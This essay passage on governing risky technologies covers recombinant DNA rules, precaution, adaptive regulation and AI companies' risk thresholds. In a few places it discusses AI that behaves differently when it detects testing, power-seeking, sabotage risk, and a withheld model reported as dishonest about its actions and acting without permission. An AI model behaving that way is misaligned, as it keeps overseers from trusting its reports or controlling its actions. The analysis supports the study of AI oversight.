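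Hendrycks and Mazeika contrast this with abstract work that uses a simplified model of some future system to design an AI that is completely safe in theory. They object that researchers who can't test their ideas have no quick way to reject the bad ones. People usually discover the crucial variables in a complex system by accident while working with it, they say, and nobody can predict every failure by analysis. They also claim that complex systems that work have always evolved from simpler systems that worked. If a crisis comes before a completely safe AI exists, untested designs will be of little use to policymakers, who will need methods that people have already tried. They add that demanding zero risk means asking for something no dangerous industry has ever achieved.

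They object to theory that researchers have no way to check, not to mathematics itself. They count a proof as empirical research if it is about systems that people can build. An example is a proof that small changes to a picture can't alter how a program classifies it.

The argument is persuasive as a criticism of attempts to solve the whole problem through theory alone, although part of its support consists of maxims. One is that working complex systems always evolve from simple ones, which is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The value of empirical research also depends on whether its lessons apply to later systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that present trojans may be very different from hidden behaviour in advanced AI, and that much empirical knowledge would lose its value if developers began to build AI differently.

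They also give abstract work some credit, saying that philosophical analysis can clarify goals and uncover possible failures. They speak well of a 2021 paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which proves that in simplified decision problems, the best strategies for many different goals involve keeping options open and gaining power. Doing so usually helps an agent achieve more, whatever its goal. The proof does not show how often real AI systems seek power, because developers' training methods don't produce perfect strategies. But it helps researchers know what to look for, much as Molina and Rowland's theory led chemists to look at chlorine.

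Another argument for theory is that passing tests doesn't prove a system is safe. It only limits how frequent failures are likely to be. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, explains that some researchers therefore try to determine mathematically whether safe behaviour is possible at all. If they proved that it was impossible for some kind of system, developers could stop looking for a perfect safeguard and work on limiting what the system can do.

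*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims to have such a proof. It argues that safety-critical engineering relies on an exhaustive list of failures, that nobody can make one for a highly capable AI, and that a safety-critical AI system is therefore logically impossible. It recommends keeping AI simple enough to verify. The argument starts from the same premise as the case for trials but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. However, its description of engineering is wrong. Engineers have never had an exhaustive list for a chemical works, and they protect people from unlisted failures by storing less chlorine or building a containment structure. The paper's advice to limit capability may still be sensible, since a less capable system, like a smaller tank, can do less damage.

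Hendrycks and Mazeika mention the further difficulty that a system might detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to reduce their emissions only during official tests. An AI system could similarly change its behaviour when it detects monitoring. Observers would then get quick, clear results that held only during the test. More trials of the same kind would not help, but a theory of why a system might behave this way could suggest a different kind of trial.

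### What holds generally, and what needs conditions

For a very wide range of complex systems, nobody can list every failure in advance. Competent specialists missed mechanisms involved in the Comet crashes, the Castle Bravo nuclear test and the ozone hole. But theory can sometimes rule out a particular failure, as it did when physicists showed that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

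Using a technology also generally reveals failures that no one had listed, provided someone is watching and the failures are neither too rare nor too slow to appear. CFCs were in use for half a century before anyone noticed that they damaged the ozone layer.

The other claims hold only under certain conditions. Errors in a trial do little harm if something limits the damage even when the theory behind the trial is wrong. The small size of a laboratory sample limits it in this way, but a danger zone based on a predicted yield may not protect people if the actual yield is larger. Feedback is quick and clear if the harm appears soon after its cause and observers can compare the system with one that lacks the suspected fault. Lessons from one system apply to the next if both work in much the same way and no new effect begins at a larger scale.

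Observed trials should therefore take precedence over theory where these conditions hold, as they do for most machines and many drugs. Where the conditions don't hold, decisions have to rest more on theory, however weak, and on precautions that require little theory. Clark makes a similar distinction in regulation. He would let individuals decide whether to take drugs of uncertain safety, once they have been fully told the known risks, since the harm would fall mainly on them. He would accept region-wide regulation of air pollution, which affects people who had no part in the decision.

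The historical record probably makes trial and error look safer than it is, because no civilisation survives a fatal mistake to report it. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) raise a more modest version of this problem by asking whether luck or deliberate effort explains why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States despite close calls. The answer matters most for irreversible errors, because even prompt and accurate observation of them comes too late.

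## When an error could be catastrophic or irreversible

Morone and Woodhouse describe four conditions that make trial and error a poor way to manage a dangerous technology. The trial may be so large that one mistake harms millions of people. The harm may be irreversible, or nearly so, as when chemicals contaminate groundwater that takes centuries to renew. Feedback may be slow. Evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. Finally, there may be too many hazards to monitor. In the 1980s American companies used more than 60,000 chemicals, and toxicologists had adequately tested only about 2,000 to see whether they caused cancer.

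These conditions make learning harder, but they don't always prevent it. In the 1870s American beekeepers noticed that new pesticides were harming their bees. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting and sprayed it as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s, advisers were telling farmers to spray only after their trees had finished blossoming. Damage to the soil took longer to appear. By the 1920s arsenic from the sprays had built up in some orchards to more than 40 times its natural level, and newly planted trees struggled to survive. Growers eventually learned from this too, but the arsenic remained in the soil.

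### Five strategies

Morone and Woodhouse examined American policy on toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic research, the ozone layer and global warming. They found parts of the same approach in all of these areas, and combined them into five strategies:

- **Protect against the worst outcome.** Regulators can ban a technology, limit its use, stop errors from leading to accidents, contain the accidents, or reduce the harm afterwards.
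- **Proceed cautiously.** They design these protections for conditions worse than they expect, and make the developer show that an activity is safe enough.
- **Test the risk.** Researchers deliberately look for harm under controlled conditions instead of waiting for it.
- **Learn from experience.** Operators report mishaps, and somebody has the job of finding the important ones among thousands of trivial reports.
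- **Set priorities.** Researchers begin with the gravest dangers and the most common uses, because they can't study everything.

The precautions are strict at first, when people know least. Regulators tighten them if tests or mishaps reveal a new danger or show that a known one is worse than people feared, and relax them if the danger proves smaller. This approach requires less from analysis than a limit on total risk does, because a test only has to help regulators decide whether a particular precaution is still necessary, not prove that the whole technology is safe.

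The system does not determine how strict the first precautions should be or how much reassuring evidence justifies relaxing them. Morone and Woodhouse call this a matter of judgement. Their evidence that the system works is the absence of an American catastrophe, which is weaker evidence than they suggest. They defined severe threats as those that could kill thousands of people a year. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, has killed about 2,500 Americans a year since the late 1990s. Morone and Woodhouse knew about asbestos but treated it as a problem of particular jobs and places.

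### Recombinant DNA: the moratorium

The strategies worked together best in research on *recombinant DNA*, in which scientists insert genes from one organism into another. The second is often a bacterium, which copies the new genes as it multiplies.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, worried that the virus's genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiment.

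Some scientists thought caution could also do harm. At a meeting on laboratory safety in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would slow the effort to control cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that he said researchers should accept some risk, even if five or ten people might die. By that summer another group had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked.

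In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the US National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, to set up a committee to test the dangers and write guidelines.

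Scientists observed the moratorium everywhere, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. They concluded, though not unanimously, that most of the research could continue under strict rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises their two principles: scientists should build containment into an experiment's design and match the strength of the containment to the estimated risk. The participants knew that their first estimates would be largely intuitive, and they expected to revise them.

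Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who attended, asked how anyone could learn what the danger was without experimenting and taking a minimum of risk. *Trust in Science* describes the same problem, in which a ban on dangerous experiments also prevents the experiments that would measure the danger. Containment addressed this problem by letting researchers study the organisms where an error would probably do little harm.

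### Recombinant DNA: tests and relaxed rules

The NIH guidelines, issued in mid-1976, set four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, required ordinary good laboratory practice, and the highest, P4, required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, all based on K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human gut. At the middle level, scientists had to use a weakened form of K-12, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

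Neither kind of containment would have been enough alone. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so if a whole litre leaked, about 10,000 of the weakened bacteria might survive. The NIH therefore required both kinds for riskier work. It also banned six types of experiment, including any that used more than ten litres of culture or released altered organisms into the environment, though it could make exceptions.

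Researchers then tested whether the organisms could escape, spread and cause disease. They gave priority to K-12, since most laboratories used it, and to the worst cases they could think of. In four sets of studies, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, and all the bacteria died within days. Another study followed 64 laboratory workers for two years and never found K-12 in their stools. By the rule of three, that study alone shows only that fewer than about 5% of such workers would carry the strain. But geneticists had used K-12 for more than 30 years without a known illness. Of almost 4,000 infections caught in laboratories, only two involved *E. coli* of any kind, and neither patient infected anyone else.

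In the main worst-case experiment, researchers tried to create a dangerous organism by putting a virus's DNA into *E. coli*, then gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations made the mice ill, and it did so far less often than the virus itself. Most scientists found this reassuring.

The NIH relaxed its rules in steps. In 1978 it reduced biological containment for K-12 experiments to the lowest level, and in 1981 it exempted most of them from the guidelines. By spring 1982 it no longer prohibited any type of experiment. In 1977 Congress had considered 16 bills to regulate the research but passed none.

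### Did the rules relax too quickly?

A minority of scientists interpreted the same results differently. In the mice, the combination that caused illness had created a new route to infection. In a related test on hamsters, altered bacteria normally caused no tumours, but they did when they carried two copies of the virus, which could happen by accident. K-12 could also settle in the gut of someone taking antibiotics. The NIH wrote rules for laboratory workers taking antibiotics, but it is doubtful that anyone could enforce them.

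Critics also objected to who made the decisions. The scientists at Asilomar were setting rules for their own work, and the NIH was both funding the research and regulating it. Representatives of public interest groups joined the NIH's advisory committee only after a government ruling in 1978, when the controversy was already fading. In *Molecular Politics*, Wright analyses British and American policy as a response to struggles among competing interests, including scientists and corporations. Fredrickson, who wrote one of the standard histories, had a stake in the subject himself because he was director of the NIH when it wrote the guidelines.

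Morone and Woodhouse doubt that self-interest explains the biologists' consensus. The US Atomic Energy Commission, like the NIH, funded the technology it regulated, yet experts never stopped arguing about reactors. They think biologists agreed because they could test their claims, while much of the argument about reactors concerned accidents that had never happened. They concede that the NIH could have tested more thoroughly, involved outsiders earlier and relaxed the rules more slowly.

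Relaxing the rules for K-12 looks justified. The evidence was strongest on survival outside the laboratory, which mattered most because an organism that cannot survive there cannot cause an irreversible epidemic. Scientists have since done vast numbers of these experiments under light precautions without a known outbreak. But by 1982 the NIH had also eased the rules for most experiments with other organisms, and feeding K-12 to volunteers had revealed little about those organisms. The lack of a known outbreak does not show that this broader decision was equally well founded.

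### Collingridge's dilemma

The biologists acted before an industry depended on their work. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a dilemma about when to control a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to control, but people usually know too little about the harm it will do to act well. By the time the harm is clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and controlling it is expensive and slow.

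*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with about 40 years of experience and finds it real but less disabling than it sounds. A new machine often causes harm in a familiar way, such as by burning fuel or leaking a known chemical, so regulators can recognise the risk early. They can also act late, as they did when they made manufacturers clean up car exhaust after Americans had put millions of dirty cars on the road. But acting late works only if the environment can withstand the damage and recover, and some natural systems collapse suddenly or never recover.

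The article also names research as an area where control has worked relatively well. In recombinant DNA research, for example, the NIH paid for most of the projects, so it could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. CFC manufacturers, by contrast, already had factories and customers when chemists discovered the danger to ozone.

People who profit from an activity can influence what others believe about its risk. Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters argued that when scientists are unsure how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate. More research may not help much if everyone waits for certainty before reducing the catch.

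To keep technology under control, Collingridge recommended decisions that people can reverse cheaply and technologies whose faults show up quickly. A city that wants more electricity, for example, could build several small power stations instead of one huge one. If the design is bad, the city can stop after the first. This is good advice when such options exist, although smaller units may cost more and some benefits come only at a large scale.

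### When nobody can learn from the error

In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a stronger claim about *existential risks*, those that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. He argued that trial and error cannot work for them, because nobody would get a chance to learn from the error. People have to foresee the danger and be willing to pay to prevent it.

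A safe record provides little reassurance about a danger of this kind. Even if a technology had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying civilisation each year, people would have a 90% chance of getting through a century unharmed.

Bostrom is right that people cannot learn from the final disaster, but they may be able to learn from smaller events that could lead to it. The NIH's researchers could find out whether E. coli K-12 survived in the gut without waiting for an epidemic. Nuclear engineers have deliberately cut off the coolant to a small test reactor to study what escapes from the fuel. Such tests help if the disaster requires several steps and researchers can safely study at least one of them, but not if the danger appears only at full scale or nobody has identified the steps.

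Bostrom's alternative also has a weakness. It relies on foresight, and experts often miss important mechanisms. If trials are too dangerous and predictions are unreliable, the remaining options are to limit the scale of the technology, keep it where people can stop it, or do without it. The precautionary principle concerns how readily people should choose these options.

### Precaution and the risks of doing nothing

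Under the weak version of the *precautionary principle*, uncertainty is not a good reason to postpone protection. Governments adopted a version of it at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under the strong version, an activity that might cause serious harm should not go ahead until its supporters show that it is safe.

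The Delaney Clause, a rule in American food law, was close to the strong version. It banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, no matter how weak the effect or how large the benefit. As chemists learned to detect smaller and smaller traces, the rule threatened to ban almost everything. Officials rarely applied it, and Morone and Woodhouse considered it too cautious.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong version gives no guidance. Banning a technology also creates risks, because people lose its benefits or use something worse. A rule that forbids every serious risk would therefore forbid both the technology and the ban. Wildavsky had made a similar point about rejecting nuclear power.

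*Social Control of Technological Risks* claims, in an extreme example, that if the United States replaced all its coal power stations with Chernobyl-type reactors, it could have three accidents like Chernobyl a year and still save thousands of lives. Air pollution from coal power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer. On the 2010 figure, the switch would save only about 1,100 lives a year, and the comparison leaves out the towns that people had to abandon. Still, it shows how much harm a familiar technology can do while attention is on a new one.

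Delaying a technology to test it is worthwhile if the delay prevents more deaths on average than it causes. Suppose a new treatment would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 1% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 10,000 people before doctors noticed. A year of testing would certainly find the fault. Waiting would lose 1,000 lives and prevent 100 deaths on average (1% × 10,000), so patients are better off without the delay. If the fault would kill ten million people, the same year of testing would prevent 100,000 deaths on average, and the delay would be worthwhile.

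The calculation requires a probability, and with a new technology the 1% may be a guess. Sunstein makes an exception when some outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to them. He thinks regulators should then pay particular attention to the worst case, while still considering what the precautions cost.

His objection defeats the strong version as a general rule, but it is less persuasive when delay is reversible and the possible harm is not. A regulator can lift a ban next year but cannot recall an organism that has spread across a continent. However, delay also causes irreversible harm when patients die during it.

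### Designs for responsible trials

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, treats the release of a new technology as an experiment on the public. In a 2016 paper he adapted the principles of medical ethics into 16 conditions for a responsible experiment. Many of them concern harm. There should be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and the people in charge should contain the risks, monitor the results, increase the scale deliberately, and be able and willing to stop. They should also avoid becoming so dependent on the technology that they cannot give it up.

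Other conditions concern the people affected, who should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve it, vulnerable people should have extra protection, and organisers should reverse any harm or compensate for it if they cannot. Some of these conditions are impossible to meet on a large scale. For example, nobody can withdraw from a change to the atmosphere the way a patient can leave a drug trial. The list is therefore most useful for small trials, and for showing which protections people lose when a trial becomes large.

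In *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, Wansley proposes a legal remedy for Collingridge's dilemma. American agencies usually need substantial evidence before they can make a rule, and while they wait, an industry grows strong enough to resist them. He would let an agency temporarily ban or limit a new technology while it organised experiments, randomised if possible. For example, it could test whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit. When the experiments ended, the agency would have to start making a rule or lift the restriction.

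The moratorium stops companies from becoming entrenched, and the experiments keep it from turning into a permanent ban by default. But Wansley recognises that experiments on catastrophic risks may be impossible or unethical, and that some harms take decades to appear. A temporary ban would end before experiments could detect those slow harms. A moratorium can also protect existing products that are more dangerous than the new one. Cigarette makers, for example, would gain if an agency kept a safer competitor off the market for five years.

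*Planned adaptive regulation* allows wider use from the start. The regulator makes a rule, sets a date for reviewing it, and pays for research into the questions the review must answer. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from a Swiss-based risk centre, cites American air-quality standards, which the government must review periodically against new research. European medicine regulators have tried approving drugs in stages, starting with the patients who have the most to gain. Some laws have a *sunset clause*, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless somebody renews it.

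Speakers at the conference said that the research is often the weakest part in practice. Companies worry that reviews will only make rules stricter, and regulators hesitate to reopen rules that they struggled to pass. Rules can also stay strict after the reason for them is gone. Regulators required extra metal in cast parts when metal casting was poorly understood. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains.

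A review date also gives politicians an opportunity to intervene. The conference discussed a planned review of American fuel-economy standards for cars. In January 2017 the outgoing administration finished the review early and kept the standards. The next administration reopened the question and weakened them in 2020. Holding the planned review did not ensure that evidence would decide the result.

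The best design depends on how quickly an error appears and whether anyone can correct it. Planned adaptive regulation suits errors that regulators can correct after the technology is in wide use. A moratorium with experiments is better if wide use would be hard to undo and the experiments can produce an answer within a few years. If an error may be permanent, the trial has to be small enough for its organisers to remove the technology completely.

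### A trial plan for an invented bacterium

In a hypothetical case, engineers have altered a soil bacterium to supply wheat with nitrogen, so that farmers need less fertiliser. The bacterium should die within 30 days unless farmers keep spraying a nutrient that does not occur naturally in soil. The worst error would be if it survived without the nutrient and spread, because nobody could then remove it from the countryside.

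A laboratory independent of the developer first tries to make the safeguard fail. Its staff grow billions of the bacteria on less and less nutrient to see whether any adapt, and mix them with wild bacteria to see whether they exchange genes. Field trials begin only if the safeguard holds.

Staff can kill bacteria in soil with steam, but this is slow and expensive, so each plot measures only 100 square metres. Bare ground surrounds it, and there is no stream nearby. These limits would still help if the engineers were wrong about the nutrient, although wind could carry some bacteria away before anyone noticed. Each stage lasts one growing season plus an observation period without the nutrient:

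| Stage | Scale | Observation period | Condition for expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 plots on one farm | 2 years | No survivors after 30 days |
| 2 | 40 plots on four farms with different soils | 2 years | No survivors after 30 days in any soil |
| 3 | 80 plots on ten farms, run by ordinary farmers | 5 years | No survivors after 30 days, and a proven way to clear whole fields |

The trial stops if anyone finds a live engineered bacterium outside a plot, or inside one more than 90 days after the last spraying. Staff then steam every plot and the surrounding ground. If they find live bacteria in a plot 30 to 90 days after the last spraying, they plant nothing new until the laboratory has explained why the bacteria survived. If the bare ground stays free of the bacteria throughout stage 2, staff can narrow it in stage 3.

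A panel that includes neighbouring farmers approves the sites and can stop the trial. The developer deposits enough money beforehand to pay for steaming and compensation, and cannot sell the bacterium until stage 3 ends. This takes about 12 years, during which farmers keep using fertiliser that pollutes rivers. If that pollution is severe, the panel could reasonably shorten the last observation period, but it would then be less likely to notice a slow failure.

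Even if the bacterium died out in every test plot, it might survive elsewhere. After 20 plots without survivors, the panel can be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of such plots would have them. If the true rate were that high, stage 2 would have survivors in five or six plots. After all 140 plots, the upper limit would be about 2%. If farmers then used the bacterium on 10,000 fields, it could survive on about 200 of them, and probably more, since fields are much larger than the test plots. These figures also hold only if the soil tests find every survivor. The same test could miss dormant bacteria every month, so staff should use two different methods.

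The panel can accept these odds during the trial because staff can steam a plot when something goes wrong. They can't steam 200 wheat fields before the bacterium spreads, so the last condition in the table requires a way to clear whole fields. If the developer doesn't have one, the bacterium should stay on the small plots even if every test has gone well.

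## Accepted risk levels for advanced AI

The plan for the invented bacterium sets in advance which results allow the trial to expand and which stop it. Companies that develop the most capable AI models write similar rules, but they don't say how probable a disaster would have to be for them to hold a model back. Britain's HSE says that an accident killing 50 people at an industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found no comparable figure in the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. The companies instead consider what a model can do, how much danger it adds to what already exists, or whether its risk can be rated with a word such as "low".

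### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that if a model can guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent, it will not release the model until filters reliably block such requests. The developer can apply this rule without estimating how many students would try.

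In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company prepares for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Three areas of ability met these tests: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

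Each area has two thresholds. A model with *High* capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with *Critical* capability could create new routes to it, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. The stricter rule makes sense because such a model could do harm before its release if someone stole it or it escaped the company's control.

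In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached it, and began a limited release two days later. Only a small group of testers got access to Astra's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Crossing the highest threshold did not prevent the release because OpenAI only had to satisfy itself that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard its framework does not quantify.

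OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's procedure as of November. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. At each stage, staff judge whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. An internal advisory group may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

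OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said this was because the new model was less honest than Astra about what it had done and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Neither fault is an ability in one of the three tracked areas, so the model might have passed a test of those abilities alone.

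Capability thresholds are useful because a developer can test a model's abilities before release, whereas nobody can count the people who will misuse it. But an ability is a hazard, and the risk also depends on who wants to exploit it and how well their targets defend themselves. Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability score is therefore only one input to a risk estimate. At the chlorine works, a capability threshold would be like a rule about the size of the tank that ignored how close the houses were. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that safeguards are hard to justify or adjust when nobody has linked them to a particular way of causing harm.

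### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline, such as tools already available. If a student can find a dangerous recipe in a library book, withholding a chatbot that can provide it prevents little harm. Like Fischhoff's argument about acceptable risk, the marginal-risk approach compares the options the decision-maker has.

The level of risk a developer accepts depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose a company releases a model only if it is at most 10% riskier than the one before. After 20 releases, the risk could be almost seven times as high (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7), even though every release passed the test.

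European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to introduce no more risk than the current state of the art. Some AI companies have written policies that allow risk to rise. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that allowed the companies to judge their safeguards relative to competitors' practices. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026.

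Each company's reasoning is sensible on its own, since one developer's restraint achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already on sale. But if all of them reason this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. They could prevent this by comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022. That comparison would become harder to test over time, because researchers would have to reconstruct what people could do without any later AI.

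### What "low" means

Developers also describe risk in words. In 2025 Anthropic examined whether its Claude Opus 4 model might cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work, and called the risk very low but not completely negligible. Cohere, a Canadian developer, rates the likelihood and severity of harms on a scale from "low" to "very high".

Describing a risk in words is reasonable when data are too poor to support a number, but "low" could mean 1 in 1,000 per year to one reader and 1 in a million to another. For a worker's risk of death, HSE puts the first at the upper limit of what is tolerable and the second at the boundary of what is broadly acceptable. Two reviewers can therefore both sign a report that calls a risk "low" without discovering that their estimates differ a thousandfold.

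### Twelve frameworks, scored

The assessment by Stelling and colleagues came from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and covered companies that had published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Its 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, fell into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governance. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, for not mentioning it, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Saying it "may consider" a measure earned a company a lower score than promising to take it.

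Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Companies scored especially low on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Some companies described the harm they wanted to avoid. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but did not say what probability it would accept. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for its thresholds for *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, because it considered them exploratory.

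No company documented a process for setting its risk tolerance or gave a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99% of attempts to trick a model into helping with an attack. Even if a safeguard met that target, someone who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success.

The scores measure what companies promise in their documents, so a careful company scores badly if its document is short, and breaking a detailed promise doesn't lower a company's score. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a report on its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share the results. The benchmark is also demanding, and some of the scorers had helped to devise it. SaferAI had contributed to the framework of G42, which came third, though SaferAI disclosed this and published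 its reasons for all 780 scores. Other assessments rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave it 21%. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which company is safest. The finding that no framework states an acceptable probability of harm is much stronger, because anyone can check it by reading the documents.

In their review of the wider literature, Ziosi and colleagues similarly list the lack of acceptance criteria tied to actual harm as an open problem. They add that nobody has agreed how to combine separate risks. A model may pass separate tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation, but developers rarely state in their frameworks whether the total risk is acceptable, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model. Aviation regulators could divide a total rate of serious accidents among 100 possible failures,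 but AI developers have no agreed total to start from.

### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause very large-scale harm, which the Act calls "systemic risk". Developers can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice. The Code requires a company to set criteria for the risks it will accept, apply them before going ahead, and explain in a report why it did so.

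The company must also leave a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that miss some of its abilities, and people getting around safeguards. In their view, companies' frameworks often lack such margins. The Code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. A company can express its estimate as a number, as ranges of probability and harm, or in words such as "moderate".

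The main American state law in force is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways. The figure of 50 happens to match the British limit for industrial sites, but the Californian law sets no maximum frequency. It requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may encourage companies to make vague promises, since these are harder to break.

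OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the Californian and European rules together and calls the risks that both cover "systemic". When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI is therefore using its own thresholds to meet its legal duties.

Some critics object to basing AI regulation on risk at all. Besides its rules for general-purpose models, the AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and imposes stricter duties on riskier ones. Companies may describe their products so that they fall into a lower category. General-purpose models are also hard to sort, because the same model can be used to suggest recipes, screen job applicants and look for weaknesses in a bank's software.

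A deeper objection, which Ziosi and colleagues cite from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, is that harm to people's rights is difficult to express in terms of risk. HSE can value preventing a death at £1 million, but there is no accepted figure for the harm of refusing someone a job because of her race, and a law against discrimination does not permit it even once in a million applications. This is a good reason to keep some prohibitions regardless of the calculated risk. It is a weaker objection to using risk to decide which systems to inspect first, because regulators cannot inspect everything.

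### Extending the British limit to everyone

HSE's societal limit, which came from a judgement about Canvey Island, provides a starting point for calculating a limit on a disaster that kills everyone. The result is only arithmetic, and no regulator has adopted it. If the permitted frequency falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, the calculation is:

- 8 billion deaths ÷ 50 deaths = 160 million
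- 5,000 years × 160 million = 800 billion years

The limit would be 1 in 800 billion per year, or roughly one in a trillion. The table applies the same method to a smaller disaster. The last column uses the rule of three to show how long a record without such an event is needed for 95% confidence that the limit was met.

| Deaths | Permitted frequency per year | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 years |
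| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million years |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 2.4 trillion years |

Nobody could verify the last limit from experience, because the universe is only about 14 billion years old. Nobody could verify it by calculation either, because an analyst would have to be almost impossibly sure that her calculation was complete. Suppose she calculates that a model meets the limit, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she has left out something important, in which case the risk is 1 in a million per year. This possibility alone contributes one in a billion per year (0.001 × 0.000001), which is 800 times the limit.

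Extending HSE's figure to a worldwide disaster is open to dispute, because HSE set it for a single industrial site. There is also no agreement on how fast the permitted frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. The steeper Dutch line cuts the frequency a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, which would put the limit at about 1 in 130 billion billion per year.

If the accepted probability of a disaster is inversely proportional to the number of people it would kill, the expected number of deaths stays at one per century, however large the disaster. Under this rule, a tiny chance of human extinction counts as no worse than an accident that kills one person every hundred years. Anyone who cares about future generations would probably want a stricter limit, since extinction would also prevent those generations from existing.

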